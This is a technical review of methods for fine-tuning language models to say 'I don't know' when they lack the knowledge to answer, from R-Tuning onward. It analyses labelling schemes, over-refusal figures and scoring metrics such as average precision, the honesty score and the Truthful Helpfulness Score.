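# Methods after R-Tuning for teaching language models to refuse questions they cannot answer

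## What R-Tuning does and where it falls short

A large language model will answer almost any question, even if its training didn't supply the facts. Without the facts, its answer is often fluent but false, which is called hallucination. One remedy is to teach the model to respond to such questions with something like "I don't know". This is called refusal, or abstention in many papers, and here it refers only to missing knowledge, not to dangerous requests. Zhang, Diao and colleagues proposed an early method for teaching refusal, Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning, in *R-Tuning* (2023). Much of the later work tries to fix problems with their method.

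Language models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of prompts with target responses, adjusting its weights to make those responses more probable. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them, which takes far less memory.

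### Why training on answers teaches guessing

Suppose the training set pairs "Where did Hippolyte Le Bas die?" with "Paris", and the model has stored nothing about this French architect. Fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for each target token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the update raises the probability of "Paris" after this question. A few such updates rarely teach the model the fact, but thousands of similar examples teach it to answer questions of this form with a city and no expression of doubt. No target contains "I don't know", so nothing in the training makes that response more likely.

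Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, put the habit into a formula. Their hypothesis is that on unfamiliar questions the model falls back on a single "blind guess", the distribution of responses that does best on average over all the unfamiliar training examples:

$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P(y), s_i)$$

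Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target for question $x_i$, and $L$ is the loss. Because $P(y)$ does not depend on the question, the guess is the same whatever the user asks. In supervised fine-tuning, this guess is the distribution of targets among the unfamiliar examples.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three versions of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When every target was the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar examples was "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that response instead. The third version had just as many "I don't know" targets but assigned them regardless of familiarity, and the resulting model refused easy and hard questions alike. The model's behavior therefore depends on which questions are labelled "I don't know" as well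 as how many, which is why so much later work is about labelling.

Guessing also spoils answers that the model could have given. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on mixtures of known and unknown facts and fitted a line to its test accuracy, in per cent:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

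$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ count the known and unknown training examples that the model has learned to reproduce, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower the score by about four points. The measured score fell by about that much, from 43.0% at the best checkpoint to 38.8% at the end of training. The model fits unknown examples slowly, so most of the drop comes late in training, and early stopping avoids most of it.

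In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence with a more recent small model, Qwen3-4B. They fine-tuned it once on 3,468 conversations and once on the same conversations after removing claims that the base model could not recall consistently. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the first model refused 4 times and the second 252 times. In the biographies the models did write, the share of claims supported by the evidence rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. Removing claims does not explain all of the change, because the rewriting step could also turn a response into an outright refusal when too little of it remained. The second model was also less informative, making 2,561 supported claims compared with the first model's 5,061.

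Benchmark scoring also encourages models to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, like an exam that gives no points for a blank answer. A developer who trains for high benchmark scores has little reason to train a model to stop guessing.

### How R-Tuning builds its training data

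Zhang and colleagues start with a set of questions with correct answers and an initial model that has not yet had refusal training. The model answers each training question once, and a program checks whether it was right. For open questions, the program looks for the correct answer in the first few output tokens. For multiple choice, it takes the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Questions the model answers correctly go into the certain set, and the rest go into the uncertain set. Later papers mostly call such questions known and unknown, but these labels are meaningful only for a particular model and test, which here is a single answer.

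The second step is to write the targets. In the main version, which Zhang and colleagues call padding, each target contains the correct answer, a fixed question about whether the model answered accurately from its internal knowledge, and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. An alternative, replacement, leaves targets in the certain set unchanged and replaces each answer in the uncertain set with a refusal drawn from 16 phrases such as "It is not known".

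The table uses three of Zhang and colleagues' example questions. The model's answers are invented for illustration, and the dots stand for the fixed question.

| Question | Correct answer | Model's one answer | Set | Padding target | Replacement target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of? | Bulgaria | Bulgaria | certain | Bulgaria … I am sure | Bulgaria |
| Where did Hippolyte Le Bas die? | Paris | Lyon | uncertain | Paris … I am unsure | It is not known |
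| Where was Blaine Willenborg born? | Miami | Miami | certain | Miami … I am sure | Miami |

The third step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these targets, with the loss computed only on the answer and the certainty phrase. At test time, the fine-tuned model answers first. A program then appends the fixed question and the words "I am", and the model's probabilities for what follows indicate how certain it is. Zhang and colleagues combine these with the probability of the answer itself into one confidence score.

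In the second row, the padding target gives the correct answer, "Paris", followed by a statement that the model is unsure. During training, "unsure" always follows a correct answer, just as "sure" does, so the model can only learn from the phrase which questions were hard for it. Training includes no wrong answers marked as unsure, although the model has to mark its own wrong answers that way at test time.

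### What replacement changes

Zhang and colleagues preferred padding to replacement for two reasons. Replacement discards the correct answers to the uncertain questions, and it produces either an answer or a refusal, so nobody can rank the model's answers by confidence. Most later methods use replacement anyway. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains on a fixed refusal sentence for unknown questions. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) does the same in its own method, CRaFT, and in a correctness-based baseline that it attributes to R-Tuning. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as training with refusal targets. A baseline called R-Tuning in a later results table may well be the replacement version.

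Whoever deploys a padded model can show only answers above some level of confidence and change that level later. A model trained by replacement has the cut-off in its weights. However, padding continues to train the model to state facts that it lacks, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. The harm was probably small for R-Tuning, because it appears mostly after many passes over the data and Zhang and colleagues made only one.

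A wrong label also does more harm under replacement than under padding. If the initial model wrongly answers a question that it usually gets right, padding still trains the model to give the right answer, but with an expression of uncertainty added. Replacement trains it to withhold the answer, which results in over-refusal, where the model refuses questions it could have answered correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions answered on a small scale. They took a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and changed the target for each of those to "I don't know". At its best checkpoint, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model that answered everything got 43.0% right. Accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% at the end of training. But at its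 best checkpoint the model that could refuse correctly answered only about 36% of all questions, roughly seven percentage points fewer than the model that answered everything.

Zhang and colleagues tried their own compromise, min-loss training. After a first stage with replacement targets, the second stage computes the loss against both the correct answer and the refusal and trains on whichever loss is smaller, so the target depends on the model's current state. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, this helped the 13B model slightly. It answered 48.33% of the questions and got 88.00% of those right, compared with 44.00% and 87.06% for plain replacement. The 3B model answered far fewer questions, 26.52%, down from 44.65% with plain replacement.

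### Results in the domains it trained on

The original single-dataset experiments used ParaRel and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Zhang and colleagues split each dataset by domain and used half the domains for training and in-domain testing, which gave 5,575 training questions from ParaRel and 2,448 from MMLU. The models were OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. The scores below are average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

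| In-domain test | Model | R-Tuning (padding) | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA-3B | 93.23 | 92.89 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-7B | 93.64 | 93.32 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-13B | 94.44 | 94.00 |
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.96 | 24.19 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 59.05 | 58.16 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 68.87 | 51.93 |

R-Tuning scores higher in every row, but five of the six gaps are smaller than one point. The exception is MMLU with the 13B model, where R-Tuning scores 68.87 and the baseline 51.93. Part of that gap arises because the baseline got worse between 7B and 13B, while R-Tuning improved by almost ten points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning left the larger model's confidence poorly calibrated. That may be right, but the table gives one figure per setting and no spread across runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the drop is.

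These are early results on small base models from 2023, all long superseded. They are reasonable evidence that the certainty phrase carries some information, but they are little help in estimating how large the benefit would be on a current model.

### How many answerable questions the model refuses

Average precision does not measure over-refusal. For the replacement version, though, Zhang and colleagues report enough to calculate it: the initial model's accuracy on all questions, the number of questions the tuned model answered, and the initial model's accuracy on those. Subtracting the initial model's correct answers on the answered questions from its correct answers on all questions gives the number that it got right but the tuned model refused.

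After R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B refused some questions it had previously answered correctly. On in-domain ParaRel, these made up about 7% of all questions, or a sixth of those it had right before training. On MMLU, they made up about 18% of all questions, or 43% of those it had right. LLaMA-7B did worse on MMLU, where it answered fewer than one question in ten after training and refused about 85% of those it had previously answered correctly. However, little was lost by refusing many of these questions, because much of the earlier success must have been luck. The model's initial accuracy was 26.77%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

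The introduction to CRaFT uses starting figures that are not accuracy when it reports that correctness-based refusal training cut accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries. The numbers come from the main results of Cheng and colleagues, who sampled ten answers to each question from Llama-2-7b-chat and counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. By that test, 45.05% of the TriviaQA questions were known. After supervised refusal training, the model answered 28.57% of all the TriviaQA questions correctly.

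The first quoted figure, 45.05%, is a strict count of known questions, while the second is a later accuracy. The initial model's real accuracy was presumably higher than 45.05%, because it would also get right many questions on which it succeeds eight or nine times in ten. If anything, the quoted fall is therefore too small. It also comes from a model trained with labels based on ten answers per question, whereas R-Tuning uses one. Cheng and colleagues also measured the same model's refusals of known questions directly. These made up 19.24% of the TriviaQA test questions, or more than two in five of the known ones.

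Zhu and colleagues measured the fall themselves, also on Llama-2-7b-chat. Correct answers on TriviaQA fell from 54.0% to 41.3% of all questions, and wrong answers from 46.0% to 18.3%. On Natural Questions, which was not in the training data, correct answers fell from 29.3% to 16.2% and wrong answers from 70.7% to 27.6%. These are the better numbers to cite, but the training mix held four refusals for every answer, and a model trained on that mix would probably lean towards refusing even if every label were right.

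### Weak points in the labels and the objective

A single answer is a noisy test of whether a model knows something. Gekhman and colleagues put each question to PaLM 2-S under ten different prompts, taking the most probable answer each time and also drawing random samples. The most probable answer was always correct on 24% of questions, and neither method ever produced a correct answer on 36%. On another 23%, the most probable answer was correct under some prompts and wrong under others, and on the remaining 17%, only random sampling ever produced a correct answer. For these last two groups, which make up 40% of the questions, whether a single answer is correct depends on the prompt or on chance as much as on what the model knows.

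In the worked example, suppose the model would say "Paris" seven times in ten and "Miami" two times in ten. The single answers in the table then put the better-known fact in the uncertain set and the near-guess in the certain one. Both errors would occur together only 6% of the time, but at least one would occur 44% of the time. Multiple-choice questions also let a model guess correctly by chance. OpenLLaMA-3B scored 21.22% on the in-domain MMLU questions before training, below the 25% expected from chance, so its certain set must have been almost entirely lucky guesses. As one would expect, R-Tuning did almost nothing for it there. Zhang and colleagues also tried R-Tuning-U, a variant that uses ten answers per question, and it generally scored higher.

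The label has only two values, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so a question the model gets right 45% of the time can receive the same target as one it never gets right. The single refusal label may also cover different kinds of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers whose internal representations resemble one another from wrong answers whose representations vary with the subject of the question. Refusal training on the first kind carried over poorly to the second, with a refusal rate of 28% in one test.

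R-Tuning also labels each training question by whether the initial model answers it correctly, and it does not update the label as the model learns. On in-domain ParaRel, LLaMA-13B answered 41.53% of questions correctly before any training and 66.53% after one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. Some of that gain may come only from practice with the answer format or with the kind of answer each relation calls for. Still, if the training questions behave like the test questions, R-Tuning assigns a refusal target to many questions that the model could answer after a little training. On MMLU, accuracy rose only from 41.41% to 42.97%, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the dataset.

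The last weakness is the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of one target response per question. It does not compare an answer with a refusal to the same question, and it has no term for how much worse a wrong answer is than an unnecessary refusal. A developer whose model refuses too often can relabel the data or change the proportion of refusals in it, but cannot directly specify a preference between answering and refusing. When Cheng and colleagues added training on pairs of better and worse responses, the model recovered many of the correct answers it had lost through supervised refusal training.

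## How refusal training is scored

When a model can refuse, each test question results in a correct answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. $P_c$, $P_w$ and $P_r$ are the shares of all test questions with each result. Many papers also report precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, or $P_c/(P_c+P_w)$. Zhang and colleagues call this accuracy when they score models that can only answer or refuse.

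The best model by one of these rates may not be the best by another. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (*Rejection Improves Reliability*, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with several prompts and after reinforcement learning. The table shows three of their results as percentages. The wrong and refused shares are calculated from the rates they report.

| Version of the model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Precision |
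|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 24.6 | 73.8 | 1.6 | 25.0 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 8.0 | 34.5 | 57.5 | 18.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.0 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 29.6 |

The version with no system prompt gives the most correct answers, the one with examples gives the fewest wrong answers, and the trained one has the highest precision. A model can also score perfectly on some of these measures and still be useless. It gives no wrong answers if it refuses everything, and its precision is 100% if it answers one easy question correctly and refuses the rest.

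### The price of a wrong answer

To rank the three versions, someone has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The average score is then $P_c - L\,P_w$. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering brings an expected $p - (1-p)L$ points, which beats a refusal when

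$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%.

On the GSM8K figures, the trained version scores highest only when $L$, the penalty for a wrong answer, is between about 0.23 and 0.42. Below that range, the version with no system prompt scores highest, and above it, a model that refused every question would outscore all three versions. If one model has at least as many correct answers as another and fewer wrong ones, it ranks higher under any positive penalty.

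### Average precision

Zhang and colleagues avoid setting a price for the padded version of R-Tuning. The model answers every question, and a program sorts the answers from most to least confident. Let $P(k)$ be the precision among the top $k$ answers and $R(k)$ the share of all the correct answers that are among them. In the usual notation, average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(R(k) - R(k-1)\big)\,P(k)$$

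Suppose a model gets two of four questions right. AP is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 \approx 0.83$ if its correct answers are first and third in the ordering, and 1 if they are first and second.

Average precision (AP) doesn't depend on the cut-off a developer later chooses, but it reflects both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When answers are ranked at random, AP on a large test set is close to the model's accuracy, so a model that knows more tends to score higher. That would explain the AP of about 25 for OpenLLaMA-3B on in-domain MMLU, where the model was mostly guessing.

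### Comparing each question before and after training

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, look at what happened to each question. Let $n_{cr}$ be the number of questions that the model answered correctly before training and refused afterwards, $n_{wr}$ the number that went from wrong to refused, and so on for the other pairs. Their prudence score is the share of refusals among questions that the model did not answer correctly at either time:

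$$S_{\text{prudence}} = \frac{n_{wr}+n_{rr}}{n_{wr}+n_{rr}+n_{ww}+n_{rw}}$$

The over-conservativeness score measures over-refusal, taking the initial model's correct answers as the questions it could have answered:

$$S_{\text{over}} = \frac{n_{cr}}{n_{cc}+n_{cw}+n_{cr}}$$

The honesty score averages the two, after turning the second around so that higher is better:

$$S_{\text{honesty}} = \tfrac12\big(S_{\text{prudence}} + 1 - S_{\text{over}}\big)$$

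A model scores 0.5 if it refuses everything or answers everything, and averages 0.5 if it refuses at random. To score higher, it has to refuse a larger share of the questions it used to get wrong than of those it used to get right.

The formulas give no credit when a wrong answer becomes correct. A correct answer that becomes wrong counts the same in the honesty score as one that stayed correct. Yang and colleagues measure such changes with a separate accuracy figure because they regard lost knowledge as a different problem from dishonesty.

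### The reliability score

Xu and colleagues combine accuracy, $P_c$, with truthfulness, which they define as the share of questions without a wrong answer, $1-P_w$:

$$\text{rely}(\alpha) = \alpha(1-P_w) + (1-\alpha)P_c = P_c + \alpha P_r$$

Because the three shares add up to 1, the score can be written in the right-hand form, in which a refusal is worth $\alpha$ of a correct answer. The model should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds $\alpha$, so a fixed $\alpha$ has the same effect as a fixed penalty.

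For their overall score, however, Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the model's own answer rate, $1-P_r$. They want to encourage a model that refuses often to try more questions, and one that answers nearly everything to be more careful. The score becomes

$$\text{rely} = P_c + P_r(1-P_r)$$

The second term is largest when the model refuses half the questions. Above that rate, replacing a refusal with a wrong answer raises the score. Xu and colleagues' trained model refused about 56% of the questions on their arithmetic test, so replacing a few of those refusals with wrong answers would have improved its score. This contradicts their stated goal, which ranks a refusal above a wrong answer.

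### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues define their Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) geometrically. They plot the initial model at $E_1 = (P_{c1}, P_{w1})$ and the trained model at $E_2 = (P_{c2}, P_{w2})$, and let $A = (1,0)$ stand for a model that gets everything right. With $O$ as the origin,

$$\text{THS} = \frac{\overrightarrow{OE_2}\times\overrightarrow{OE_1}}{\overrightarrow{OA}\times\overrightarrow{OE_1}} = \frac{P_{c2}P_{w1}-P_{w2}P_{c1}}{P_{w1}} = P_{c2} - P_{w2}\,\frac{P_{c1}}{P_{w1}}$$

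THS is the correct rate after training minus a penalty, which is the wrong rate after training multiplied by the initial ratio of correct to wrong answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially answered 66.8% of MMLU questions correctly and 33.1% wrongly. After CRaFT, it answered 53.3% correctly and 9.6% wrongly, so its THS is $53.3 - 9.6 \times 66.8/33.1$, or about 34.

In other words, the price of a wrong answer is $L = P_{c1}/P_{w1}$. A short calculation shows what this implies. If the initial model never refuses and has accuracy $a$, then $L = a/(1-a)$, and putting this into the rule above gives a break-even of exactly $p = a$. THS therefore favours answering a question only when the chance of being right exceeds the initial model's accuracy on that test set. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the standard varies a good deal:

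| Test set | Initially correct (%) | Initially wrong (%) | Price of a wrong answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science exam questions) | 80.6 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 | 33.2 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 | 59.7 | 0.7 | 40% |

A model might answer every question it is at least 50% likely to get right and refuse the rest. Under THS, it loses points on TriviaQA for answering questions on which its chance is between 50% and 67%, and on Natural Questions for refusing those on which its chance is between 40% and 50%. The same 50% threshold is therefore too low to maximize THS on TriviaQA and too high on Natural Questions.

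Letting the penalty for wrong answers vary keeps a model from raising its expected score by refusing at random. Random refusal removes correct and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the expected THS is zero on any dataset. With a fixed penalty, the model could score higher on a hard test simply by refusing more. The next table compares the two approaches for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the fixed-penalty scores calculated at $L = 1$ from Zhu and colleagues' results.

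| Training | TriviaQA, THS | TriviaQA, $L=1$ | Natural Questions, THS | Natural Questions, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 33.6 | 0.0 | −19.4 |
| Correctness-based refusal training | 18.8 | 32.2 | −0.1 | −8.4 |
| CRaFT | 21.5 | 32.6 | 0.4 | −8.5 |

By THS, refusal training helps on TriviaQA and makes no difference on Natural Questions. With a fixed penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, equal to the credit for a correct one, it slightly hurts on TriviaQA and helps on Natural Questions. THS better shows whether the model has learned which questions to refuse, because CRaFT's fixed-penalty score on Natural Questions is only about half a point higher than random refusal at the same rate would give. But a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good would be no better off on TriviaQA after training.

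THS is also a poor way to compare different initial models. After CRaFT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 43.5% of TriviaQA right and 10.9% wrong, better on both counts than Llama-2-7B-chat, with 38.5% and 12.9%. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the lower THS, 21.5 against 23.3, because it started out more accurate and THS therefore deducts more for each of its errors.

### Testing the counterexamples to older scores

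Zhu and colleagues introduced THS after constructing four hypothetical models on which older scores seem to fail. All four start from a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and Zhu and colleagues consider each better than the one before.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Honesty score | Reliability score | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.10 |
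| M2 | 30 | 15 | 55 | 0.794 | 0.548 | 0.15 |
| M3 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| M4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

M2 has as many correct answers as M1 and five fewer wrong ones, so it should rank higher under any positive penalty for wrong answers. The reliability score ranks it lower because both models refuse at least half the questions, and in that range extra refusals lower the score. This flaw is small here and comes entirely from tying $\alpha$ to the answer rate. With any fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the score puts all four models in the expected order.

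The honesty score also ranks M2 below M1, in this case because M2 refuses 15 of the questions that the initial model got right, while M1 refuses 10. M2 makes up for this by correctly answering five questions that the initial model got wrong, but those answers don't raise its honesty score. The score also doesn't distinguish M3 from M4, because neither model gives a wrong answer or refuses a question that the initial model got right. The honesty score therefore fails as a single overall ranking, but it is still informative about over-refusal when read alongside accuracy, as Yang and colleagues intended.

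In fact, the honesty score and THS are closer than the counterexamples suggest. If training only turns answers into refusals and the initial model never refused, some algebra gives

$$\text{THS} = a\,(2S_{\text{honesty}} - 1)$$

The two scores rank models trained from the same initial model identically unless training changes which answers are correct. A model that improves only its refusals can reach a THS of at most $a$, which for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is 67 points on TriviaQA and 40 on Natural Questions.

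Zhu and colleagues also criticise the truthful rate used by Cheng and colleagues, which adds correct answers to correct refusals. They list it as 0.80 for M1 and 0.75 for M2, but the definition and their own counts give 0.70 for both. The tie reflects a different view of errors, since the truthful rate treats an unnecessary refusal as just as bad as a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues are right that average precision can't distinguish M3 from M4, but it was designed to measure how well answers are ordered.

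The four examples show that some older scores can rank a worse model first, but none of them supports the particular penalty THS gives wrong answers. Each model gives at least as many correct answers as the one before and no more wrong ones, so a fixed penalty of 1 or 5 per wrong answer would rank them the same way.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most general benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, which amounts to $L = 0$, so a guess has an expected score of $p$ and a refusal scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under this grading, refusing is never the best response, whatever the beliefs about which answer is correct. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate a refusal below a fair response that contains fabrications. *On the Fundamental Limits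 of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about a similar list of benchmarks.

Their remedy is to state in the prompt a threshold $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For example, a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 points. Some human exams work similarly, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the argument on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They gave four frontier models a simple check against errors, in which the model answers twice and refuses if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores when the prompt does not mention how answers are graded.

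| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score at $L=1$ | Score at $L=1$ with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check is worth adopting for all four models if each error loses a point, but for none of them if only accuracy counts. Stating the penalty of 1 in the prompt also raised scores without the check, most of all for Grok 4, which rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, which is worse than if it had refused every question. Stating the penalty therefore does not ensure that a model can judge its own chance of being right.

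The experiment shows that the choice of score can reverse a decision about one method. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from developers choosing models by accuracy. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also produces guessing, even when no benchmark is involved. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests that leave the penalty for wrong answers unstated are closer to ordinary use.

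By 2026, some developers had begun to penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" of one point for a correct answer and minus one for a wrong answer. They consider this better than plain accuracy but note that its 50% confidence threshold for answering won't suit every use. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a numerical confidence with each answer. A Brier score, the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), measures how accurate the confidence is. Each user can then set their own confidence threshold for accepting answers.

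Testing models at several stated penalties for wrong answers would help to separate their ability to predict which questions they will get right from their overall tendency to refuse. A single THS figure combines the two. A model trained to refuse at one built-in cut-off may do well at one penalty and badly at the others.

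## Labelling questions from repeated samples

R-Tuning labels each question based on one answer, so a question that the model gets right three times in ten has a 30% chance of being placed in the known set. Later methods sample several answers to each training question. A program can count the correct answers if there is an answer key, or otherwise measure answer agreement, which is how similar the answers are, whether or not they are correct.

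### Counting correct responses

Yang and colleagues sample ten responses to each question at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. They call the share of correct responses the question's expected accuracy.

One of their example questions is which orchestral conductor was married to one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*. The answer is Daniel Barenboim. Suppose three of the ten responses name Barenboim, four name Colin Davis, two name Simon Rattle and one names Neville Marriner. The model did give those three wrong names before refusal training, but the counts are illustrative. The expected accuracy is then 0.3.

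Yang and colleagues compare three ways of turning this expected accuracy into training targets. ABSOLUTE applies a threshold, which they set at 0.1 in their main experiments. If at least one of the ten responses is correct, the target is one of the model's own correct responses. Otherwise, it is a fixed refusal. CONFIDENCE uses the same threshold but states the expected accuracy before the answer, as a percentage (CONFIDENCE-NUM) or a phrase (CONFIDENCE-VERB). MULTISAMPLE has no explicit threshold. It makes a training pair from each of the ten responses and replaces every wrong response with a refusal.

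| Method | Training pairs | Targets for the Barenboim question |
|---|---|---|
| ABSOLUTE | 1 | Daniel Barenboim |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | 1 | "I'm only about 30% confident …", then Daniel Barenboim |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 1 | a hedge such as "I'm not completely sure about this, but", then Daniel Barenboim |
| MULTISAMPLE | 10 | Daniel Barenboim three times, a refusal seven times |

None of these targets contains a fact that the model failed to produce, so training on them avoids the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found in teaching models answers they did not know.

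Ten samples still give only a rough estimate of how often the model answers a question correctly. When three of ten responses are correct, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A low threshold also counts some questions as known because of a lucky guess. If the model gets a question right one time in twenty, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten samples is correct, in which case ABSOLUTE trains the model to answer it.

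The threshold sets how much risk of error is acceptable in the trained model's answers. By the break-even rule for a penalty of $L$ points per wrong answer, a threshold of 0.1 suits a penalty of one ninth of a point. Cheng and colleagues counted a question as known only if all ten answers were correct, which suits a penalty of about nine points or more. The same responses to the Barenboim question make it known under the 0.1 threshold but unknown under Cheng and colleagues' rule.

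MULTISAMPLE also has a threshold, but it is hidden in the loss. Let $a$ be the share of correct responses and $r$ the probability that the trained model refuses. If one ignores differences in wording among the correct responses, the average loss on the question is

$$-a\ln(1-r) - (1-a)\ln r$$

This is smallest at $r = 1-a$, so training pushes the probability of refusing the Barenboim question towards 0.7. Yang and colleagues test their models at temperature 0, where a model gives the more probable response. A model that had learned the proportions exactly would refuse whenever its expected accuracy was below about 0.5, whereas ABSOLUTE trains the model to answer questions with an expected accuracy as low as 0.1.

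### Results on TriviaQA

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, chosen so that the model initially answered half correctly at temperature 0. The table gives their scores for honesty, prudence and over-conservativeness, the last of which measures over-refusal. Accuracy counts every response that contains the right answer, even if it also contains a refusal phrase.

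| Method | Honesty | Prudence | Over-refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 50.00 | 0 | 0 | 73.71 |
| Prompt that permits refusal | 60.64 | 33.77 | 12.50 | 64.70 |
| ABSOLUTE | 68.88 | 47.70 | 9.94 | 71.30 |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | 74.37 | 61.11 | 12.38 | 69.80 |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 74.12 | 58.91 | 10.68 | 73.34 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 75.91 | 67.72 | 15.89 | 68.88 |

ABSOLUTE and CONFIDENCE-VERB are the fairest pair to compare because they use the same threshold and number of examples, and both make two passes over the data. Adding the confidence prefix raised prudence by 11 points, accuracy by two and over-refusal by less than one. This suggests that the model learns more from a graded label than from a bare answer-or-refuse label. Yang and colleagues mention that the higher accuracy could also come from the extra computation the prefix gives the model before it answers.

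The scores do not measure whether the stated confidence is right. A wrong answer that begins "I'm really not sure about this" counts the same as one that begins "I'm absolutely certain", because the program that detects refusals looks only for phrases such as "I'm not able to". A user who read the prefixes might find the CONFIDENCE models more useful than the table shows, or be misled by them.

MULTISAMPLE has the highest honesty score, but it differs from the other methods in more than its labels. It turns 8,000 questions into as many as 80,000 training pairs. Yang and colleagues partly compensated by training it for one pass over the data and the other methods for two, but at their batch size of 8, it still received about 10,000 updates, compared with 2,000 for the others. Its training data also contains at least as large a share of refusals as ABSOLUTE's, because it adds refusals for questions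 that the model sometimes gets right.

The different threshold may matter more. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues find that raising the threshold for ABSOLUTE makes the model both more prudent and more prone to over-refusal. MULTISAMPLE differs from ABSOLUTE in the same way, scoring 20 points higher on prudence and 6 points higher on over-refusal. Separating the effect of the labels from that of the threshold would require comparing the two methods at equal rates of over-refusal.

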